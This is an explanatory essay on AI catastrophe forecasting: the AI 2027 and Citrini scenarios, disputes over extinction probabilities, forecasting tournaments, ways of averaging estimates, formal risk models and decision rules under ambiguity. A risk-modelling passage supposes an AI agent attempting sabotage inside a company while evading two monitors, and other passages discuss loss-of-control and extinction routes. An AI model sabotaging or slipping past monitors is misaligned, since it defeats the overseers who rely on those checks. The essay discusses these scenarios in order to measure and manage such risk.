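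In November 2025, about two months before these stories, the authors had added a note to the introduction of *AI 2027* explaining that they didn't know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their median estimates had been later. The note was much easier to find than the original footnote, but some journalists still got the forecast wrong.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project began moving its forecasts earlier again in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. On the team's reading, AI's contribution to the speed-up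 was five months ahead of the scenario.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expected AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the probability of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%, but their subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out the range. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, quoted the range accurately but then summed it up as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". He objected that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon surpass experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, recorded many other sceptics, as well as people who had moved their own dates forward. Those who moved their dates were responding largely to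 METR's measurements, so their changes of mind are not evidence that stories change beliefs.

Publishing a probability doesn't prevent misreading if the headline contains only a year. RCP8.5 had no likelihood attached and came to be called "business as usual". *AI 2027* came with pages of forecasts, but people still wrongly took it to give a date for the end of the world. Readers did have some reason to treat it as a forecast, because its authors said they were aiming for accuracy.

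### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, made no such claim for *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which it published with the investor Alap Shah on Sunday, 22 February 2026. In the opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Citrini calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and says it aims to prepare readers for neglected risks. The rest is written as a memo from June 2028, in which AI has replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has collapsed, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38%.

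Share prices fell the next day. The stocks Citrini had named all lost several per cent, according to Oninvest, which cites Barron's. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Fortune (2026) reported that the essay had "gripped Wall Street" and that the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal based on current economic data. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to the 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened some listeners despite announcements that it was a drama.

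The comparison may be unfair to the investors. If a company would lose 80% of its value in Citrini's scenario, and investors raise the scenario's probability from 2% to 7%, the share price should fall by about 4%, even though they still think the scenario very unlikely. The investors could have understood the disclaimer and concluded that they had been neglecting a risk, which is what Citrini wanted. Or they could have sold because they expected other people to panic. Bloomberg's "partly" also matters, because fears about AI had already caused several sell-offs over the previous year.

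### What the disclaimers could and couldn't do

Readers can infer from a disclaimer such as "not a prediction" that the author doesn't expect the story to come true, but not whether its probability is 0.1% or 30%. The *AI 2027* disclaimers did contain that kind of information, but a reader had to find it, understand the difference between a mode and a median, and remember it when the authors revised their dates. A first line such as "we think there is about a one-in-five chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027" would have been easier for readers. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo still believed in roughly that figure after the delay.

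Nobody knows whether such a line would have worked, because nobody published a second version of either scenario with a probability at the top or recorded what readers believed before and after reading. Headlines show only what editors wrote, and share prices also reflect everything else that happened that day. Both scenarios are famous because people reacted strongly to them, so they are a poor guide to how officials read a document that drew less attention, such as the UK government's five scenarios.

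An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the same AI story with no label, with the label "not a prediction", or with a probability in the first line, and assign another group to read no story. They would ask everyone how likely people are to lose control of AI by any route. If all three versions raised that estimate equally compared with the no-story group, that would suggest that neither disclaimers nor probabilities reduce the effect that Tversky and Kahneman found.

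## How reliable are probability estimates of AI catastrophe?

A probability attached to an AI scenario can help readers only if it is roughly right. Nobody can check an estimated probability of human extinction against what happens, so readers have to decide whether to trust it based on the reasoning behind it or the forecaster's record on other questions.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must justify doing so to them, and that nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction from AI. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and that forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful.

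Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. For extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

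A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

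Without past cases or a theory, forecasters must rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the *superforecasters*, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor examined these forecasters' reasons and found mostly speculation, with no quantitative models of what would happen once powerful AI existed.

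Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record does not show that a forecaster estimates rare risks accurately. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that they never go below 1%, so they greatly exaggerate one-in-a-million risks. If ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will report, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and as 1/ε⁶ under squared error. With a 1% floor, that is about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under squared error.

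This calculation overstates the problem because the two forecasters answer different questions and have different luck. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and only the thousand or so with a true probability below 1% would matter. Larger errors would take fewer questions to detect. For example, someone who gives each of 300 events a 1% chance expects about three to happen, but if the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will.

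Researchers could therefore find out whether a forecaster generally overestimates the probability of rare events. They still couldn't tell whether skill at forecasting earthquakes and bank failures extends to forecasting extinction from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends mainly on the lack of a reference class for such an extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score has an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, which they think pushes unsure forecasters towards the high end of their range. This last argument is weaker, because a forecaster who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 5% gets the best expected score by reporting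 the average, about 2.5%, which is also the right estimate of the event's overall probability.

### Hickman's reply

In a reply the same year, Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus and co-wrote the main paper on the 2022 tournament, pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor make judgments of likelihood themselves. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates. Hickman asked how much the risk would increase and what the range was.

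Narayanan and Kapoor had criticized the tournament because a repeat might produce different numbers. Hickman thinks changing numbers are useful because they show how new evidence affects people's views. Her example is a Metaculus question, opened in December 2021, on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, one magazine wrote that Moscow "probably" wouldn't attack and President Biden spoke of a "distinct possibility" of an invasion, much like the phrases that Kent's colleagues had defended.

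The Ukraine forecasts support using numerical probabilities in a fast-moving crisis, but the forecasters had plenty of relevant news and learned the outcome within eleven weeks. People who forecast extinction by 2100 have little comparable news to draw on and can't check their forecasts that quickly.

Hickman also imagines two people who disagree about the probability of extinction from AI. One puts it at one in a million, the other at 10%. They consider how their estimates would change if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand if it happened. The second already expects such an attack and would barely change their estimate.

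The first person's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of a situation where the risk is one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times their stated estimate. This inconsistency supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said only that extinction was very unlikely and that an attack would worry them. But consistency doesn't show that an estimate is well founded, and the second person's 10% is consistent without having any better basis.

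Narayanan and Kapoor's main point still holds after this exchange, since no record or theory shows that 3% is a better estimate of extinction from AI than 0.3%. But their policy advice doesn't follow from it. As one reader objected under their essay, if nobody knows the risk, nobody knows that it is low enough to leave AI development unrestricted. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in effect that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a political principle, and people who think governments should act early against possible catastrophes will reject it however good the forecasts are.

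Narayanan and Kapoor found that probability estimates of AI catastrophe lacked a record of accuracy and a model of how the harm would happen. Later work has tried to supply first the record and then the model.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants answered questions with dates from the next few years to 2100, explained their reasoning and argued with one another for four months. They were offered money for persuading others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the medians for extinction from AI by 2100.

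| Group | Median estimate | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.0–4.0% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.5–10% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

These figures date from before the release of ChatGPT and don't show what the same people think now. It still matters that neither side materially changed the other's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The researchers find this puzzling if the forecasters were carefully weighing evidence, since each side should have learned something from the other. It makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views once they no longer expect to be proved wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially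 extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

A smaller follow-up brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk from AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. The groups disagreed largely because they had different views of how the world works, many of which had little to do with AI.

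### Who was right about AI progress

By September 2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
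|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Other results from the tournament count against inferring that the experts were also right about extinction. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology, and there they were less accurate than the superforecasters. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50.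 It cost $7.50. The experts may expect too much of new technology in general, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than inaccurate ones. Individual forecasters were not especially accurate either, since they failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

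Accuracy on short-term questions is still some evidence of accuracy on extinction, because a forecast of extinction depends partly on how fast AI improves. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so that result should shift a neutral observer towards the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but this counts much of the same evidence four times, since all four reflect the same improvement in language models.

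But a forecaster who was wrong about the speed of progress may not have been far wrong about extinction. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 gave a 40% chance that AI would become powerful enough to threaten humanity by 2100, and a 1% chance that it would then cause extinction. The overall chance of extinction is 0.4%, close to the group's median. If the forecaster now considers powerful AI certain, the overall chance rises to 1%, still only a third of the AI experts' median of 3%. To reach 3%, the forecaster would also have to raise their estimate of the chance that such an AI would cause extinction, and results from a mathematics contest provide little evidence about that.

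More forecasts will resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Sarma and colleagues note that the field does not yet have enough resolved forecasts to measure anyone's calibration.

### How wording changes the answer

The tournament's expert groups were small, so surveys of AI researchers are a useful comparison. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, the largest such survey until then. This is the survey with the median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely the long-run effects of such machines were to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5% and the mean 9%.

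Grace and colleagues then gave each respondent one of three more direct questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Among respondents asked about future AI advances causing this outcome, 47% gave it a chance of at least 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about human inability to control AI causing it. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. The difference is small enough that chance could explain it, but it resembles the error Tversky and Kahneman found, in which people judge an event more likely when a cause is added to its description.

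Question wording had a larger effect on dates. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied that machines would reach a 50% chance in 34 years.

The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a far bigger effect in a survey of college graduates that accompanied the tournament. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave them the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

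At least one of these answers must be far off, and titotal suggests that both formats influence people, since percentages make them think of numbers from 1 to 100 and "1 in X" makes them think of lotteries. The experiment both changed the format and added the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Experts who have thought about AI for years might also change their answers much less than the public. But most published expert estimates come from questions asked in percentages, and a survey that tried both formats on experts would show how much the format changes their estimates.

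### The panels of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it questioned nine times between the summer of 2025 and June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

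| Median expert estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This format separates the speed of progress from its consequences, which the 2022 extinction question combined. A reader who has followed AI since then can choose the row that looks closer to the truth, or weight the two. If the reader considers them equally likely, for example, the chance by 2100 would be about 6%.

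The panel's answers are hard to use as weights. When it began in 2025, it asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario had best matched events. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a probability. It corrected the wording after critics objected, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The difference matters because an expert could be sure that AI in 2030 will fall short of the rapid scenario and still expect 23% of the panel to choose it.

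MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for its June 2026 study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as before, but "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy also counted, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

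Even with this low threshold, the result is hard to reconcile with the estimates from the institute's panel. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The institute's experts and superforecasters gave no more than a 25% chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2031. Both results could be right if the 18 risks largely overlap, or if the MIT experts were mostly thinking of damage to democracy and privacy. Otherwise, two large groups of experts gave widely different estimates for the next five years, within a few months of each other.

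Forecasts of smaller events will at least give forecasters a track record. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62% chance of an event of that size by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%, so superforecasters are not always the less worried group. But the exact wording of a question can spoil such tests. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster who had correctly expected the government to step in would have received no credit.

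### Averaging the estimates

To give a single number, a report has to combine estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the result can depend more on how they are combined than on which experts are asked. If three experts give estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 30%, the mean is about 10% and the median is 1%. Another common method, the geometric mean of the odds, multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 1.6%. A ministry that would buy a shutdown system only if the risk were at least 2% would buy it if it used the mean, but not if it used either of the other two methods.

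Changing one expert's answer shows what each method responds to.

| Three estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 30% | 10.4% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 90% | 30.4% | 1% | 4.3% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 30% | 10.3% | 1% | 0.16% |

Estimates of a rare event's probability can differ by several orders of magnitude, so theary choice of average matters. The highest estimate largely determines the mean. The geometric mean also responds strongly to the lowest: if one of three forecasters moves from one in a thousand to one in a million, it falls tenfold. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. The choice made little difference for the estimates of bin Laden's presence in Abbottabad, where the mean was 69% and the median 70%.

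The right way to combine experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be, the mean is the correct probability. If the 30% estimate comes from someone who misread the question, the median is safer. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts. But that comparison covered only questions with known answers, and the median cannot correct a bias that most of the group shares.

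The same choice arises when a forecast has several steps. The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* reports a survey of 42 people, mostly readers of forums on AI risk, who answered questions based on Carlsmith's six steps. Their direct estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI averaged 23%, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Multiplying their average answers for the six steps gave 19%. The essay then treated the answers to each step as a range of possible values and calculated the resulting spread of overall probabilities, which gave a best estimate of 1.6%.

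To see how this happens in a simpler case, suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible totals are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, because one low step makes the total low, but their mean is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%. Like the 9%, the 1.6% is a typical value, and the mean would still be about 19% if the steps' values were independent.

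*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* sensibly concludes from the spread that research should try to establish whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. But someone who has to decide before that research is done faces both possibilities, so the typical value understates the overall risk.

### What formal risk models add

Engineers in other industries estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by breaking each accident down into parts. The nuclear industry did this on a large scale in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main techniques and how developers could apply them to AI.

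A *fault tree* starts with an accident and traces it back to its causes, linked by AND where all are needed and OR where any one is enough. An *event tree* starts with a triggering event and follows its possible consequences. In one of Touzet and colleagues' examples, a company releases an AI model that can design convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt it, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure.

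Suppose an AI agent does serious damage inside a company only if it attempts sabotage and two monitoring systems both miss it. If the chance of an attempt is 10% and each monitor has a 10% chance of missing it, a fault tree that treats the monitors' failures as independent gives a risk of 0.1%. But if both monitors use the same AI model and always fail together, the risk is 1%.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, identifies such links between parts as a major weakness of current models. Most models assume that the parts are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Estimating the links takes a lot of work, since a model with five parameters has ten pairs and one with ten parameters has 45.

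Where data are scarce, modellers get the numbers for each part through *structured elicitation*, in which they train experts to give calibrated probabilities and follow a set procedure to limit bias. In the Delphi method, which the MIT study used, experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for cyberattacks in which modellers start from historical losses and ask experts how an AI system with given test scores would change the chance of success at each stage. A computer then draws values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a distribution of annual damage.

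This partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that forecasters offer no models. As with Carlsmith's table, outsiders can see which assumption affects the result most, and data from tests or incidents can replace some of the guesses. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but both show that better monitoring would prevent more of it than any other measure, which may be all a company needs to know.

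The models still require judgment, though. Touzet and colleagues say that quantitative methods are not necessarily more accurate than qualitative ones, and that their results are only as good as their assumptions. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Some modellers now use language models to simulate the experts, which is cheap but circular, because the estimates then depend partly on the same kind of system whose danger is being estimated.

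Nobody can yet check models of AI catastrophe against the outcomes they are meant to predict. An actuary can compare a flood model with flood records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophe, and the models are meant to help prevent the events that would produce them. Models of cyberattacks can draw on some past losses, but loss of control has no historical parallel, and some researchers who map it in detail decline to estimate its probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), for example, traces the failures that could lead to extinction and the barriers that could stop them, but gives no probability.

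Jackson and colleagues add that many current models may give only lower bounds on the risk, because they include only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. But the results are lower bounds only if the estimates for the included routes aren't too high, which nobody can confirm. A lower bound can be enough for a company to decide which monitor to fix first, but a regulator can't conclude from it that the total risk is below 1%, because the routes the modellers left out might be more likely than those they included.

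## Choosing a policy with and without probabilities

A regulator who can't tell whether the chance of losing control of AI is 0.3% or 3% still has to decide what companies may build. Some decision theorists argue that anyone who chooses consistently acts as if they had settled on a probability, while others have devised rules for choosing without one.

An invented example shows how the decision rules differ. A government can choose light regulation of AI, staged regulation that lets companies build more capable systems only after safety tests, or a halt. The losses below include any benefits of AI that people would miss out on. The example assumes that the policy affects how much harm dangerous AI does, but not whether AI is dangerous.

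| Policy | Loss if AI is benign | Loss if AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 100 |
| Staged rules | 10 | 40 |
| Halt | 30 | 30 |

### Expected utility and Savage's theorem

The standard advice is to maximise *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The numbers in the table already measure how bad each outcome is, so here this means choosing the policy with the lowest expected loss. If *p* is the chance that AI is dangerous, the expected losses are:

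- light rules: 100*p*
- staged rules: 10(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 10 + 30*p*
- halt: 30

Light rules are best if *p* is below 1/7, or about 14%. Staged rules are best if it is between 1/7 and 2/3, and a halt is best if it is above 2/3. The government therefore doesn't need an exact figure. If one expert says 20% and another says 50%, both should recommend staged rules.

The best-known defence of this advice comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he started from people's choices instead of assuming that they had probabilities in mind. His main conditions for consistent choices are roughly these:

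- The person can rank all the options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- If two options have the same result in some event, that result makes no difference to which of them the person prefers. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*.
- The person never chooses an option that is worse than another whatever happens.
- Which of two events the person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

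Savage proved that anyone who meets these conditions, and a few technical ones, chooses as if they had given every event a probability and were maximising expected utility. The survey *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls such theorems the most compelling argument for expected utility.

For example, a minister may say that nobody can know the odds and then choose staged rules. If the minister accepts the losses in the table and meets Savage's conditions, the choice implies a probability of the dangerous case between 14% and 67%. Further questions would narrow the range. If the minister would switch to light rules once the loss from light rules in the dangerous case fell from 100 to 50, the implied probability is below 50%.

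This supports the claim that a decision to prepare implies some view of likelihood, but it gives no reason to trust a published estimate. Savage's conditions require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, point out that someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can meet all of them. So can a minister who puts the danger from AI at 0.01%, and another who puts it at 90%. The probabilities implied by a person's choices may not even match what that person believes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*.

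Gilboa and colleagues argue that choosing an arbitrary probability can be less rational than admitting ignorance. They imagine a US administration deciding whether to go to war with a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about the chance that the country will have them within a year, and the best decision would be different at 90% than at 20%. Gilboa and colleagues think the administration could hardly defend a war by saying it had picked 90% to be consistent.

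They describe two common ways to choose, and admit that both are imperfect. One is to keep to a default, such as peace, unless there is good reason to abandon it. This favours the status quo, and with AI people disagree about what the status quo is. It could mean letting companies keep building new systems without new rules, or keeping to the systems that already exist. The other is to prepare for the worst case, which can violate the sure-thing principle.

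### Choosing when the odds are unknown

Many people violate that principle deliberately. In 1961, Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and the player chooses between two bets:

- $100 if the ball is red
- $100 if the ball is black

The player then chooses between two more:

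- $100 if the ball is red or yellow
- $100 if the ball is black or yellow

People often choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. Both choices have known odds, since exactly 30 balls are red and exactly 60 are black or yellow. But the only change in the second pair is that a yellow ball wins either way, so the sure-thing principle requires someone who prefers red in the first pair to prefer "red or yellow" in the second. No probability for black can explain both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

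Ellsberg gathered his evidence by questioning people informally, and he acknowledged that some, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to Savage's conditions. But other thoughtful people violated the conditions and stood by their choices after reconsidering them, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him. Ellsberg thought they were responding to *ambiguity*, meaning that their information about the odds was scarce, unreliable or conflicting. He counted wide disagreement between people as one sign of ambiguity, and people's estimates of AI risk differ widely.

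Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned this attitude into a rule. A person with too little information to settle on one probability considers a set of them, finds each option's lowest expected value across the set, and chooses the option for which that value is highest. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red is worth $33 on average, whatever the mix, while a bet on black could be worth nothing. A bet on "black or yellow" is always worth $67, while "red or yellow" could be worth as little as $33. The rule therefore produces the choices that Ellsberg observed.

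Gilboa and Schmeidler proved a theorem like Savage's, but they weakened the condition that corresponds to the sure-thing principle and added a condition that people like to hedge. In the urn example, a player can hedge by tossing a coin to choose between black and yellow, which gives exactly a one-in-three chance of winning however many balls are black. People whose choices meet the theorem's conditions act as if they had a set of probabilities and judged each option by its lowest expected value across that set. The theorem doesn't determine which set they should have.

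Suppose the government thinks the chance that AI is dangerous lies between 2% and 30%. The expected loss is then between 2 and 30 under light rules, between 10.6 and 19 under staged rules, and always 30 under a halt. Staged rules have the lowest worst-case expected loss, so the government would choose them under this decision rule.

In this example the worst figures all come from the top of the range, so the government acts as if the chance were 30%. It would make the same choice if the range were 29% to 30%. A government that thought 2% three times as credible as 30% could instead take a weighted average, 9%, and choose light rules. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule doesn't allow such weighting, so whoever sets the upper limit has much influence over the decision.

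### Worst losses and worst regrets

If the government won't rule out any probability, the set runs from 0 to 100%, and the rule becomes the older *minimax* rule of choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst-case loss is 100 under light rules, 40 under staged rules and 30 under a halt, so the government should choose the halt.

Under this rule, a government can give up a great deal for a tiny gain. If staged rules lost nothing when AI was benign and 31 when it was dangerous, minimax would still select the halt. The government would lose 30 if AI was benign in order to save 1 if it was dangerous, even if it had good reason to think AI was benign.

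*Minimax regret*, which Savage discussed, picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. A policy's regret is how much more it loses than the best policy for the same case. If AI is dangerous, the best policy is a halt, which loses 30. Light rules lose 100, so their regret is 70. Staged rules have a regret of 10 in both cases, which is the smallest worst-case regret of the three policies.

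| Rule | Light rules | Staged rules | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if *p* is 5% | 5 | 11.5 | 30 | Light rules |
| Expected loss if *p* is 20% | 20 | 16 | 30 | Staged rules |
| Worst expected loss if *p* is 2–30% | 30 | 19 | 30 | Staged rules |
| Worst loss | 100 | 40 | 30 | Halt |
| Worst regret | 70 | 10 | 30 | Staged rules |

Adding an option that nobody chooses can overturn the sensible compromise that regret seems to favour. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme of defences that would lose 60 if AI were benign and nothing if it were dangerous. The best result in the dangerous case is now 0, so the worst regret from staged rules rises to 40. The halt's worst regret is still 30, and the new programme's is 60. To minimise its worst regret, the government should now switch from staged rules to a halt, although it has learned nothing new about either. Ellsberg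 notes that people who minimise regret violate Savage's requirement of a consistent ranking.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that when people learn something between decisions, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can lead them to base choices on money they have already spent, or to avoid information. Suppose a player in Ellsberg's game can pay a fee so that a yellow ball also wins. The organiser draws a ball, announces whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, lets the player bet on red or black. A player who sticks to the plan that looked best beforehand will bet on black if they paid the fee and on red if they didn't, even though the fee is irrelevant to the bet once the ball turns out not to be yellow.

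A player who reconsiders after the announcement would instead switch to red, which is now the cautious bet because there may be no black balls. The original plan, "black or yellow", guaranteed a two-in-three chance of winning, and switching to red reduces the guaranteed chance to one in three. A player who foresees this would pay not to hear the announcement. By the same logic, a government could refuse a free safety test because it expected to react badly to the result.

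Siniscalchi (2009) replies in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* that these results reflect basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The criticism matters little for a decision a government makes once, but staged rules require it to decide again after every round of tests. A government that uses a range of probabilities should also decide in advance how it will respond to each possible test result.

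Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people avoid the unknown urn out of a habit that is rational when an opponent might rig the odds. They consider it a mistake when nobody can change the odds. The same caution may well be rational for a regulator that relies on tests a company has chosen and run on its own model, because the company could influence the results.

### When a disputed probability matters

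The size of the possible catastrophe affects how much probability a government needs before it acts. Suppose light rules lose *L* if AI is dangerous, and staged rules lose 0.4*L*. If AI is benign, they still lose 0 and 10. The two policies have the same expected loss when

*pL* = 10(1 − *p*) + 0.4*pL*, which gives *p* = 10 / (0.6*L* + 10)

This is the *break-even* probability, above which staged rules are better than light rules. The last column assumes that a halt still loses 30 in both cases.

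| Loss from light rules if AI is dangerous (*L*) | Staged rules beat light rules above | A halt beats staged rules above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.50% |
| 100,000 | 0.017% | 0.050% |

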